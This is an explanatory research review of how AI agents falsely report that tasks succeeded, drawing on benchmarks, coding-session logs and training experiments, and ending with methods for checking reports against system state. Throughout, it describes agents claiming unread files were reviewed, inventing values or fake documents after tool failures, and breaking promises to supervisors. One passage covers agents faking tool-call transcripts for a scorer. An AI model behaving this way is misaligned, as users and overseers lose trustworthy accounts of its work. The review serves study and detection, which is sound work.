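False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures, 30% to 35% of those of the two Claude models, and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. These shares don't reflect how often each model failed, so a model that rarely fails could have a high share and still mislead fewer customers than a model that fails often but has a low share.

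The low figure for telecom is hard to interpret. Advani suggests that a customer who can check the phone gives the agent less opportunity to make a false claim, but treats this as a hypothesis because telecom is the only such domain and produced just 15 false successes. The phrases may also lower the figure, since many of them concern refunds, orders and bookings, and a false "Your internet should be working now" would match none of them. An agent that can't fix a phone may also be more likely to hand the customer to a human, which counts as an honest failure.

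### What the "false success" label includes

The label is based on a closing message and a failed run, which may concern different parts of the task. Suppose a customer wants to cancel one order and return another. The agent cancels the first, forgets the second and closes with "Your order has been cancelled." The statement is true, but because the run failed and the message contains "has been", the method records a false success, when "undisclosed gap" would be a better description.

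Searching for the phrase "has been" can also flag an honest refusal, such as "That order has been delivered, so it is too late to cancel." A human reviewer read 100 of the runs labelled as false successes and agreed with the label in 92, so errors of this kind are probably uncommon. The review is less informative about partly true reports. The reviewer was asked to classify how the agent closed the conversation, and Advani doesn't describe comparing each claim with the database or say how many claims were partly true.

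A run can also fail for a reason unrelated to the agent's claim. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), an airline or retail run passes only if the database is correct and the agent has told the customer certain facts. An agent that correctly issues a refund and truthfully says "Your refund has been processed" could still fail because it left out a flight time.

Grading errors also push the count up. When a benchmark wrongly fails a run, the agent has probably done the job and said so, which produces the combination the method counts, a failing grade and a claim of success. Vaghasiya and colleagues found wrong verdicts in tau2-bench, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) mentions audits that found problems with the tasks and scoring of tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench.

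The phrase matching also misses some false reports. A message that reports a nonexistent refund and then says "I cannot change your seat" matches both sets of phrases, so its run is counted among the 361 ambiguous ones. On balance, 616 seems a fair estimate of how many failed runs sounded like successes, though the number that contained an outright false statement is probably lower.

### Agents that report their own status

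Partly true reports are less of a problem in AppWorld, Advani's second source of runs, because the agent makes a single claim about the whole task. AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, including versions of Gmail, Amazon, Spotify and the payment app Venmo. It has 457 functions and 750 tasks (*Position*, 2026). A task uses 9.5 functions on average, and later calls often need the results of earlier ones. An agent ends its run by sending a status of "success" or "fail" to a simulated supervisor, and a program then checks whether the apps are in the right state.

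Advani used public records of 8,190 runs by GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, all much older than the models in the customer-service study. The runs used four agent designs. Two of them always sent a "success" status when they finished, so Advani excluded their runs, along with runs that stopped without sending a status. That left 1,879 failed runs, and the agent had reported success in 1,425 of them, or 75.8%.

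By the paper's figures, 71% of the 2,014 "success" reports sent by the two remaining designs were false. The equivalent estimate for airline and retail was 12%, but the models, tasks and agent designs all differ, so the comparison can't show which difference matters most.

In a typical false success in AppWorld, the agent made many calls that read data, such as payment histories or liked songs, omitted the call that would have changed something, and reported the task complete. The share of failures reported as successes fell from 88% on the easiest tasks to 70% on the hardest. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely reported success had made 23 calls on average, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure.

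### Reviews that leave files unread

Both of those studies start from failed tasks. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, instead compare what agents say they did with what they did, whether or not the result is any good. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five scenarios in which an agent reviews a large set of files and writes a short brief:

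| Scenario | Files that count | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Security audit | 100 | assess the security of a billing service |
| Infrastructure review | 100 | assess a company's infrastructure and say what to fix first |
| Release check | 221 | decide whether a payments service is ready for release |
| Proof review | 240 | check a collection of mathematical proofs |
| Sprint planning | 519 | turn a software team's backlog into a plan |

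The prompts ask the agent to say how it scoped its review, so an honest agent has an obvious place to mention what it skipped. All the files for a scenario fit into each model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once), so no agent had to skip a file for lack of space.

The researchers use the tool results to measure which files were read. For each file, they list the lines that appear in no other file of the scenario. The file counts as touched if at least one of those lines appears in a tool result. Opening the file, searching it or printing many files together can all produce such a line, but a file name alone isn't enough. Reading by subagents, which the main agent starts and directs, also counts.

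This test is lenient because an agent that sees one line of a 500-line file gets credit for the whole file. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines.

Twelve models attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three that involve code, which left 1,140 runs. The agent left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of them. An LLM judge then compared the agent's reply and its brief with the list of untouched files and sorted these incomplete reviews into three groups. In 52.8% of the incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything. In 27.5%, it did not mention the gap, and in the remaining 19.6%, it admitted the gap. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading. Together, these make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews and 55% of all runs.

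These are the results for eight of the models, in percent:

| Model | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Left it unmentioned | Claimed a full review | Misleading share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59 |
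| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76 |

Grok-4.6 and Claude Fable 5 have almost the same misleading share, but for different reasons. Grok mostly did not mention the files it had skipped, while Fable nearly always claimed to have read them. When Claude Opus 5's review was incomplete, it always either said so or made a false claim.

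The explicit claims are the stronger evidence. Smyth and colleagues acknowledge that a reviewer can reasonably search for the riskiest files and skip the rest, and some users would assume that a one-page brief was prepared this way. That doesn't justify an agent saying it read all 240 proofs when it didn't. Counting only these explicit claims, 36% of all runs contained a false statement about what the agent had read.

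The rates also depend on the choice of tasks. The researchers made the file collections large and spread the evidence across them, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have worsened that model's results. The benchmark shows that current models will make false claims about long, tedious work, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they would do so after a five-call request such as the one about Sarah.

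### Does splitting the work help?

One remedy is to have subagents share the reading. Smyth and colleagues ran six Claude and GPT models another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half of the runs and forbidding them in the other half. Requiring subagents raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3% and reduced incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600.

Among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share that was misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The increase came from the Claude models, since the GPT models were already above 90%. Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents do not improve honesty.

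That is a fair reading of the incomplete reviews, but a user doesn't know in advance which reviews will be incomplete. Across all 600 runs in each half, requiring subagents reduced the number of misleading reports from 276 to 183, or from 46% to about 31%, because the agents had fewer gaps to misreport.

### Missed defects

Smyth and colleagues also planted between one and four defects in each scenario, such as a backup job that fails while reporting success. They then checked whether the agent's brief mentioned each one:

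| What the agent did | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32% |
| Skipped files and left the gap unmentioned | 42% |
| Skipped files and claimed a full review | 58% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 77% |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. The rate is per planted defect, although the paper's discussion describes it as the likelihood that a run misses at least one.

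The honest agents missed the most defects, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where defects were hard to spot. In general, agents missed defects because they hadn't read the evidence. They reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read every relevant line, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. A false claim doesn't make the review worse, but it removes the user's reason to check the work again.

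An agent can read a file and still describe its work falsely. The researchers gave a model a single faulty proof and asked for the usual approval. In some runs, the model approved the proof after restating the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change. In those runs it also claimed that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none, unlike the others, and that it had checked the argument line by line. The measure of touched files can't detect this, because the model did open the file.

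### Complaints from real coding sessions

Benchmarks can't show how often people meet false reports in ordinary work. The best evidence comes from programming, where developers sometimes publish their session logs. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions with agents such as Cursor and Claude Code. Using a language model to search the sessions, they found 16,118 episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done.

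In one session, a developer asked the agent to verify, item by item, that task 211 was complete and working. The agent replied that all 10 parts were in place and that the feature worked end to end. The developer then tried to add an IP address and got an error because the database lacked a column the feature needed.

Inaccurate reports of this kind featured in 22.58% of the recorded complaints, or about 3,640. These recorded cases affected at most 18% of sessions, assuming no session had more than one. The study can't count false reports that developers missed or fixed without comment, so the true figure could be higher.

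Tang and colleagues also report that inaccurate reports made up a growing share of complaints between February 2025 and April 2026. Complaints of all kinds became rarer over the same period, so this doesn't mean that false reports became more common. The growth may also reflect a shift toward command-line agents, whose sessions were concentrated in the later months. Inaccurate reports make up 27% of complaints about these agents, compared with 20% for agents built into a code editor. Within each type of agent, the upward trend was not statistically significant.

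### Reports that nobody had complained about

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked a random sample rather than relying on complaints. They took one report from each of 435 sessions, all from one of the two collections that Tang and colleagues used, and compared its claims with the record of the work up to that point. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%), and two or more in 100 of those.

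The 37% figure is about twice the 18% ceiling from the complaints, which suggests that many false claims draw no objection. However, the two studies count different things. Yang and colleagues include claims that go beyond the evidence, even if they might be true, and mistaken explanations of how software behaves. They also caution that 37% describes their sample, not the whole collection. Nearly all the sessions in that collection used Claude models, so the figure is weak evidence about other companies' agents.

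To find out what false claims look like, they separately examined 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Some claims fall into more than one group:

| Problem | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69% | The agent says "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong place. |
| Misreported observation | 13% | It says the number of pending tasks rose from 6 to 14, when there were 10. |
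| Faulty explanation | 12% | It says a program omits a message in test mode, but the user's output includes the message. |
| Misattributed evidence | 8% | It calls a new version "deployed and healthy" on the strength of a check on the old one. |

Only 13 of the 339 claims in this set misstated whether or when the agent had taken an action, or what that action had changed. Much more often, the agent had done real work but overstated the result. In the first example, a user wanted changes added to a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code). The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests successfully and uploaded the result, but to the project's main repository instead of the contributor's own copy. The user discovered the mistake because the pull request still showed conflicts.

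Someone who checked only that the tests had passed and the upload had gone through would have believed the report, just as someone who checked only that an email had been sent would miss that it went to the wrong address.

The set probably underrepresents hard-to-check fabrications, because it includes only claims that a user doubted. But it suggests that looking for missing tool calls would catch only a minority of false reports in programming.

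Fixing the problem took a median of three further messages from the user and about six minutes of recorded agent activity. The means were higher, at 4.3 messages and 13 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages during these exchanges, compared with 18% in other sessions. The faulty software itself, rather than the false report, caused some of this dissatisfaction.

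### Promises the agent cannot keep

An agent can also mislead the user about what it will do later. Suppose it emails Sarah the report and tells the user, "I'll let you know when she replies." That message ends the run, so the agent can't keep this promise unless it has a tool that can watch the inbox or schedule another run.

*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) separates three failures of this kind. In the first, the agent promises something that none of its tools can do. In the second, the agent claims to have already done something, as in "Done! I've set a reminder", without having made the call. In the third, the agent promises something and has a suitable tool but never calls it, so the failure is also an omitted call. All three can be detected as soon as the agent replies, by comparing its message with the available tools and the calls it made in that turn.

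The researchers wrote or collected 293 requests that invite a promise, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." They first gave these requests to four small open models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, that had no tools and no information about when they would run. The models failed in 45.9% of replies. They made an empty promise in 37.2% of replies and claimed to have done something they hadn't in 8.7%. In most of the other replies, they openly declined or told the user how to get the result another way.

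GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of the same cases and, across all the conditions, never claimed an action it hadn't taken. It was also the judge for the whole study, including its own replies, but self-grading is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

The figure for the small models depends on the choice of requests. About half the requests came from templates that the researchers wrote, and 52% of the replies to those were failures. The failure rate was 26% for requests based on real commands to voice assistants and 12% for those from customer support. The judge also flagged some acceptable replies, and after correcting for these, the researchers put the overall rate at 31.5% or more.

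Giving the models a scheduler lowered the failure rate to 14.8%, because they could keep many of their promises. But even with a memory tool, models said in 10.4% of replies that they had saved something when they hadn't made the call to save it.

Tang, Shen and colleagues also tested three fixes. The first adds a few facts to the prompt, such as that the agent runs only when the user writes. The second adds instructions, such as never to promise a later action without scheduling it. The third checks each finished reply and has the model rewrite any that fail. The table shows the failure rates for the small models, and how much more often they refused requests that they could have carried out:

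| Fix | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Extra refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | – |
| Facts | 25.0% | 14.7% | 1.9 points |
| Instructions | 5.3% | 10.4% | 8.8 points |
| Rewriting | 3.4% | 2.3% | 0.8 points |

Rewriting the replies looks best, but the same checker selects which replies to rewrite and scores the results, so these figures probably overstate how well it works. Rewriting also leaves the tool calls unchanged, so the user learns that there is no reminder but still has to set one.

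The facts made no difference once the models had a scheduler, because telling a model that it can't act later doesn't make it call one. The instructions, which do tell it to make that call, lowered the failure rate by only 4.4 points and led the models to refuse requests for reminders they could have set.

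## Why models report success they have not achieved

An agent that falsely says it has booked the meeting with Sarah may not have noticed that the booking failed. Or it may have noticed the failure and carried on, because the request gave it no obvious way to report a problem or because its training rewarded replies that look finished. It may also have used its reasoning to justify a claim of success instead of checking whether the booking went through. Researchers have tested some of these explanations much better than others.

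### Failures that look like successes

A failed tool call may return a normal response with the status "ok" but no useful content, instead of an error. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tests what a model tells the user when this happens. Each of its 1,024 questions asks for an exact value from a fictional company system, such as a bank account balance. The model has to call a tool to get the value, but every call, including retries, returns something unusable.

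The main results cover the 688 questions that asked for something the tool was supposed to supply. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from Google, answered them with instructions to base its answers on the value the tool returned. An LLM judge counted a reply as dishonest if it presented a value that the tool's response didn't support. The judge also counted a refusal as dishonest if the reason given was false, such as "I am not able to access account balances" when the model had a tool for doing so.

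By this standard, 14.1% of the replies were dishonest. The rate depended heavily on how the tool failed:

| What the tool returned | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|
| "ok", with the value redacted | 45.3% |
| "ok", with a garbled value | 23.3% |
| "ok", with out-of-date information | 18.6% |
| "ok", without the field that held the value | 14.0% |
| "ok", with an empty result | 8.1% |
| "ok", cut off before the value | 3.5% |
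| a server error | 0% |
| a timeout | 0% |

All 97 dishonest replies followed a response marked "ok". When the tool returned an error, the model always reported the failure honestly.

The word "fabrication" makes some of these replies sound worse than they were, because it covers both invented values, such as "The current balance is $4,182.30", and replies that repeat the tool's useless output, such as "The current balance is #Zx!!". Repeating the output is a bad answer, but the user can see that something went wrong. The redacted and garbled cases, where there is something to repeat, account for 59 of the 97 dishonest replies. Sethi and colleagues don't separate the two kinds, so the rate of convincing false values could be well below 14%.

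One tested remedy helps explain the cause. Telling the model to begin each reply with either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" reduced dishonest replies from 97 to 6. Telling it to verify the result, without requiring the status line, left about 45.

Gemini could recognise nearly all of the bad responses when it had to judge them, although the instruction helped by listing what counts as a failure, including empty results and redacted placeholders. The model could therefore probably detect these failures, but in most of the dishonest runs it seems not to have checked for them.

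Every tool call in the test fails, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would get a perfect score. The test therefore doesn't show what drawbacks the status line would have in ordinary use.

Developers rarely give agents guidance on what to do when a tool fails. Sethi and colleagues read the standard prompts of nine frameworks for building agents and found that none included such instructions.

### When the failure is plain to see

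In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 tasks with a visible tool failure, such as a crashed test run or a missing attachment. When the models were given an ordinary prompt, human annotators found a false claim of success in 22.8% of the replies. This seems at first to contradict the zeros in that table.

Separating the tasks by how the user asks mostly resolves the conflict. The user makes a neutral request in a fifth of the tasks. In the rest, the user expects a particular answer, is in a hurry, forces a choice between options or presses the agent to conceal the failure. Zhu and colleagues report results by type of request for GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron Super 3. The rate was near zero for neutral requests, urgent requests and those with an expected answer, but 85% for forced choices.

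Those forced choices produced 102 of the three models' 171 false claims, and most of the other 69 must have come from the tasks about concealment. The two studies therefore agree that a model nearly always reports the failure when it sees an explicit error and gets an ordinary question.

Forced choices are a special case. Suppose the test runner crashes and the user wants a one-word answer, "pass" or "fail". Either word would be a false report, and the only honest reply is one that breaks the format. The agent should break it, but the user has made that harder. (The tasks also differ in content from one type of request to the next, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.)

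Giving the models a place to report problems helped here too. When they had to fill in four fields, for status, evidence, limitation and next action, the rate of false claims fell to 0.8%. Instructing them not to claim anything unsupported lowered it only to 9.3%, and the effect varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 5's rate fell from 34% to 3%, but Nemotron's fell only from 26.5% to 20.5%.

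### Carrying on without the tool

In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran three strong models on tasks from four public benchmarks and noted which tools every successful run had used. They then removed those tools, which left 1,036 tasks that should have been impossible. Annotators checked 283 of them and confirmed that 94.7% were impossible.

Nine models then had to decide whether each task was feasible and stop if it wasn't. GPT-5.5 did best but still carried on with 23.5% of the impossible tasks, averaged over the four benchmarks. Qwen3.5-9B carried on with 73.9%.

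Cheng and colleagues call many of these runs "false positives", in which the model got the right answer to an impossible task. They checked 100 of them by hand and found that in 91 the model had given a final answer without calling any of the required tools. They suspect the models had memorised answers from the public benchmarks during training.

That explanation assumes the answers were correct, which the paper's numbers make doubtful. For every model and benchmark, the number of supposedly correct answers equals the number of tasks on which the model failed to stop. If the count were accurate, DeepSeek-V4-Flash would have solved 106 of 107 customer-service tasks without the necessary tools, even though it solved only 17% of the original set with them. The count much more likely includes every run that continued, whether the answer was right or wrong. Some models may well have memorised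 answers, but the 91 cases are weak evidence for it.

They are better evidence of a simpler pattern, in which models that lack a tool often answer anyway instead of looking for a workaround or stopping. Whether this misleads anyone depends on how the model describes the source of its answer, which the study didn't measure.

The same models detected the gap far more often when one model planned the task and another carried it out. Working alone, Qwen3.5-122B went ahead with 57.8% of the impossible tasks. When it wrote the plan and GPT-OSS-120B did the work, the pair went ahead with 2.6%. Cheng and colleagues think this is because a planner has to list what the task requires before either model calls a tool. The models working alone were also instructed to judge feasibility first, so that instruction was evidently not enough.

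### Making up the missing file

The most troubling cases involve agents that create false evidence. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks with an obstacle in the way, 40 of each kind:

- The tool for reading an attached file is broken.
- The file opens but doesn't contain the answer.
- The file won't open, and a readable file with a similar name sits in the same folder.
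- The agent has to download a document and then do something with it, but has no download tool.
- The agent has to do the same with a document that doesn't exist.

When the reading tool was broken, the models answered without reporting the problem 62.5% of the time on average. When a similar file was nearby, they used it without telling the user 53.6% of the time. In the download tasks, agents sometimes wrote a document themselves, saved it under the requested name and presented it as the real one.

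These are the results for six of the models, in percent:

| Model | Broken reading tool, not reported | Fake file, no download tool | Fake file, no such document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 97.5 | 42.5 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 72.5 | 35.0 | 70.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.0 | 17.5 | 52.5 |
| GPT-5 | 62.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0 | 5.0 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.5 | 22.5 | 25.0 |

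The judge accepted any hint that a file was synthetic as disclosure, so the fake-file rates exclude openly labelled substitutes. GPT-5 often wrote substitute files, but it labelled them.

Some of these agents clearly had access to evidence that they had failed. In one run, an agent was looking for a patient's dose of the drug Xarelto, and its log recorded "Dose found: None". The agent then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. Guo and colleagues selected this case and nine others as illustrations, so the logs don't show how often agents do this.

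The high rates of unreported failure in this study are surprising because its broken tools returned error messages, and the rates after errors in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* were zero. The answer format explains part of the difference. Many tasks with a broken tool or an irrelevant file required a fixed format, such as one option from a list. Without that requirement, unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus and from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2. This fits the result for forced choices, but much of the difference remains unexplained.

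Another possible reason is that these agents could do other work after the error. They could search the web and list the files in a folder, so a failed call might be several steps back by the time they wrote the reply. Gemini had only one tool, which kept returning the same error. Guo and colleagues similarly suggest that agents treat an error message as a minor glitch and fill the gap from memory. Neither study tests this directly.

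A second job also gives the agent something else to report. When the researchers asked only for the download, DeepSeek failed to report the problem in 70% of runs, down from 90%, but fake files were no less common. An explicit instruction not to guess and to report anything unusual helped more, but DeepSeek still left the failure unreported in 25% of the runs where it applied, down from 63.8%.

### What a grader rewards

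These experiments show when models hide a failure, but not why they would have learned to. Many researchers suspect the cause is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, a program or another model.

Suppose that in every attempt at the request about Sarah, the agent sends the report but forgets the booking. In some attempts it claims to have booked the meeting, and in others it admits that it hasn't. What it learns depends on what the grader can see. These scores are invented:

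| The grader sees | False claim | Admission | What training strengthens |
|---|---|---|---|
| only the reply | 1 | 0.5 | the false claim |
| only the calendar | 0 | 0 | neither |
| both, and gives credit for honesty | 0 | 0.5 | the admission |

A grader that sees only the reply can't tell a real booking from an invented one, so it scores a confident false claim above an admission of failure. Most graders catch some false claims but not all. If a grader catches a fraction *d* of them, and scores those 0 and the rest 1, a false claim earns 1 − *d* on average. An admission that scores *h* does better only if *h* is greater than 1 − *d*. If *h* is 0.5, the grader has to catch more than half of the false claims. If *h* is 0, a false claim scores higher on average unless the grader catches every one.

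If a grader checks only the calendar, a model that failed to add an event gets the same score whether it admits the failure or claims success. A model that had learned elsewhere to end with confident claims of success would therefore not be trained out of the habit.

Halstead and Westover apply this argument to o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. In their example, the user asks for the result of some code and insists that the model carry out the algorithm exactly as written. A grader that sees only the output can't tell whether the model did so, and may prefer a reply that claims it did.

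Training could produce false claims even if no grader rewarded one. Smyth and colleagues point out that if training tasks are easy, the model nearly always does the work it reports. It might then learn either to finish the work or merely to say it is finished, and it would score the same either way. The difference would appear only on a task so long or tedious that doing the work takes much more effort than claiming to have done it.

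### Evidence that training is to blame

In an early example, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), at the research lab Transluce, found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code, though it had no tool for doing so. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributes o3's false claims about its actions to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. This explanation carries more weight than an outsider's guess because OpenAI can inspect its own graders.

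OpenAI then trained later models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The results partly support its explanation. GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained against deception, had the lowest fake-file rates in Guo and colleagues' study, but it still failed to report the missing download tool in 72.5% of runs. The newer GPT-5.6 models misled the user in most of their incomplete file reviews. The new rewards seem to have changed the models' behaviour on some tasks without removing their general tendency to report success they have not achieved.

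Some false claims are hard to explain by rewards. After spending 36 seconds reading documents for a user, o3 described the job as a weekend's work. A grader would have no obvious reason to like that remark, but such remarks are common in human writing, so the model may have imitated one.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on saved versions of o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with those preferences swapped. In the test, each model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping its word and completing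 a coding task.

These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78, and it also grew in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences only by falsifying a report to regulators. In tests of neutral coding habits, such as using single or double quotation marks, the grader's supposed preferences gained influence during training. Results for conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less, so the late version had not just become more suggestible in general.

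This is good evidence that reinforcement learning made this model's honesty depend on what it had learned about its grader. It doesn't show that the released o3 behaved the same way, since safety training came later. The late version also broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the change in its behaviour came from the documents about honesty. Højmark and colleagues did not test whether the model falsely reports that work is done, which is different from breaking a promise.

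The evidence on overselling in everyday work is much less formal. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes months of work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Greenblatt calls the problem "apparent-success-seeking" and mainly blames how developers grade tasks that are hard to check.

In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can handle several jobs without waiting for each to finish. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. In its report, it described this as an "additive approach". When Greenblatt asked whether it had converted the program, it replied that it hadn't.

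Greenblatt found this typical. The models tended to skip the parts that were hard to do and hard to check, and they usually admitted it when asked. Training with graders that miss such gaps would produce this pattern. But the evidence comes from one person's experience, mostly with long, difficult tasks that the agent did on its own, and Greenblatt had no access to the training. The admissions are also ambiguous, because a question such as "did you complete the full instructions?" hints that something is missing.

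A LessWrong post, *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, disputes part of this interpretation. Its author agrees that the behaviour is real and annoying but thinks it looks like a reflex, not the pursuit of a reward. Telling the model that the user dislikes overselling should remove its reason to oversell, but the model keeps doing it.

The two views overlap, since Greenblatt also suspects a jumble of habits that scored well in training, with no single goal behind them. Rewards can produce a habit that isn't a way of seeking them and that may persist after the rewards stop. The method used on o3 could help determine whether Claude's overselling is this kind of habit. If Claude oversold its work just as often after learning that graders punish overselling, that would suggest it is.

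### Reasoning that argues for completion

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they reply, which should give them a chance to catch a false claim. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Laksh Advani found no sign that this helped Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which had the highest share of false successes among the eight models in simulated customer service. According to Advani, the model used its reasoning to explain why the requested action should have worked, without checking the state of the database, and then told the customer that it had worked.

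In a hypothetical refund task, an agent that checks its work might write, "The refund call returned no confirmation, so I should look at the order again." An agent that argues for completion might write, "The customer is eligible and I have the order number, so the refund has gone through." The second agent gives two reasons, but neither shows that the refund went through.

Advani also reports that Qwen's reasoning averaged 1,274 characters in its false successes, compared with 486 for other models. Qwen may write longer reasoning whatever the outcome, so it would be more useful to compare its false successes with its successful runs and the failures it reported. Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 can also reason before it answers and had the lowest share of false successes. The finding comes from one model in one benchmark.

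Cheng and colleagues made a fairer comparison by switching reasoning on and off in the same models. With reasoning, two medium-sized Qwen3.5 models each carried on with impossible tasks about 15 points less often. The largest did so slightly more often, 44.7% of the time instead of 40%. In the runs they read, reasoning sometimes led the largest model to suggest outside services the user could try, whereas without reasoning it just said it had no suitable tool. On this evidence, reasoning helps more often than it hurts, though deciding whether to stop is a different task from reporting what happened.

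### Is it deception?

Halstead and Westover describe "intentional deception" in o3-mini's reasoning. Greenblatt, who has seen many misleading reports from Claude, doubts that most of them are deliberate and suspects they come from something closer to motivated reasoning. They disagree partly because they are describing different models and partly over what counts as intentional deception.

To show that an agent intended to deceive, a researcher would need evidence that it had registered the failure and that its claim depended on the effect it would have, since an agent can also make a false statement by mistake. The "Dose found: None" log is partial evidence of the first. Testing the second requires changing the circumstances, for example whether anyone can check the claim. If the agent claims success when nobody can check but admits failure when someone can, its reports depend on their consequences,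 but if it makes the same claim either way, habit is the simpler explanation.

The o3 experiment is the closest to such a test. In one run, the model writes "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor," and then breaks the promise. The researchers picked that run as an illustration, and written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives a model's behaviour. The difference between 87% and 9% is stronger evidence because it doesn't rely on the model's own account.

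A 2026 incident also suggests that agents sometimes fake records for a grader to read. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. Smyth and colleagues report that the evaluation organisation METR found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The agents expected the scorer to read those transcripts and had tried ways of tampering with them. This behaviour is much harder to explain as a mistake than a cheerful closing message is, but it happened in an unusual setting.

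Most studies of false reports avoid asking why the model made them. Smyth and colleagues, for example, identify overclaims from the agent's record alone. This is sensible because a user who wrongly expects to meet Sarah at 14:00 has the same problem whatever caused the false report.

The formal definition in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* doesn't mention intent either. It applies whenever the report makes a task look successful and the run shows that it wasn't. But the paper also compares agents to employees who lie to their superiors to avoid punishment, and its title uses the word "deceivers". This language implies intent, which the measurements don't show. The label "dishonest" in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* also implies intent, even when it is applied to a reply that merely repeats "#Zx!!".

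The cause of a false report matters to developers because the remedies differ. An agent that didn't check its work needs clearer error messages or a status line. An agent whose honesty depends on what it expects a grader to see may pass every test it recognises and still misreport its work elsewhere.

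## Checking a report of success against what was done

A developer can check each of an agent's reports before the user relies on it, even without knowing why the agent misreports its work. Suppose the agent emails Sarah the budget report and searches Thursday's calendar but never books the meeting, then replies, "I've sent Sarah the report and booked half an hour with her on Thursday at 14:00."

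### Four checks on one run

Reading only the final message is the weakest check. The message here is specific and half true, and nothing in it suggests a problem with the booking.

A stronger check is to give an LLM judge the record of the whole run and ask whether the agent succeeded. The judge has the evidence, because the record contains a calendar search and no call that creates an event. But it has to detect the missing call even though the record ends with a confident claim of success.

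The third check splits the reply into claims and searches the call log for a call that supports each one. "Sent Sarah the report" matches a call to the email tool, but the log has no call that creates an event to support "Booked half an hour".

The strongest check is to read the changed state back from the system. If an agent reports scheduling a meeting with Sarah on Thursday but never created the event, a search of Thursday's calendar for events with Sarah will not find it.

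The last two differ when the agent leaves the booking out of its reply and writes only "I've sent Sarah the report." Every claim is now true, so comparing claims with the log finds no fault:

| Check | Reply claims the booking | Reply mentions only the email |
|---|---|---|
| Read the final message | misses it | catches it if the reader remembers the request |
| LLM judge reads the run | may miss it | may miss it |
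| Compare claims with the log | catches it | misses it |
| Read the calendar | catches it | catches it |

### Judges against simple classifiers

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani tested five LLM judges on 295 tau2-bench runs. About a third of the runs were false successes, and the rest were genuine successes and honest failures. Each judge assessed whether the agent had completed the task and rated its confidence in that verdict.

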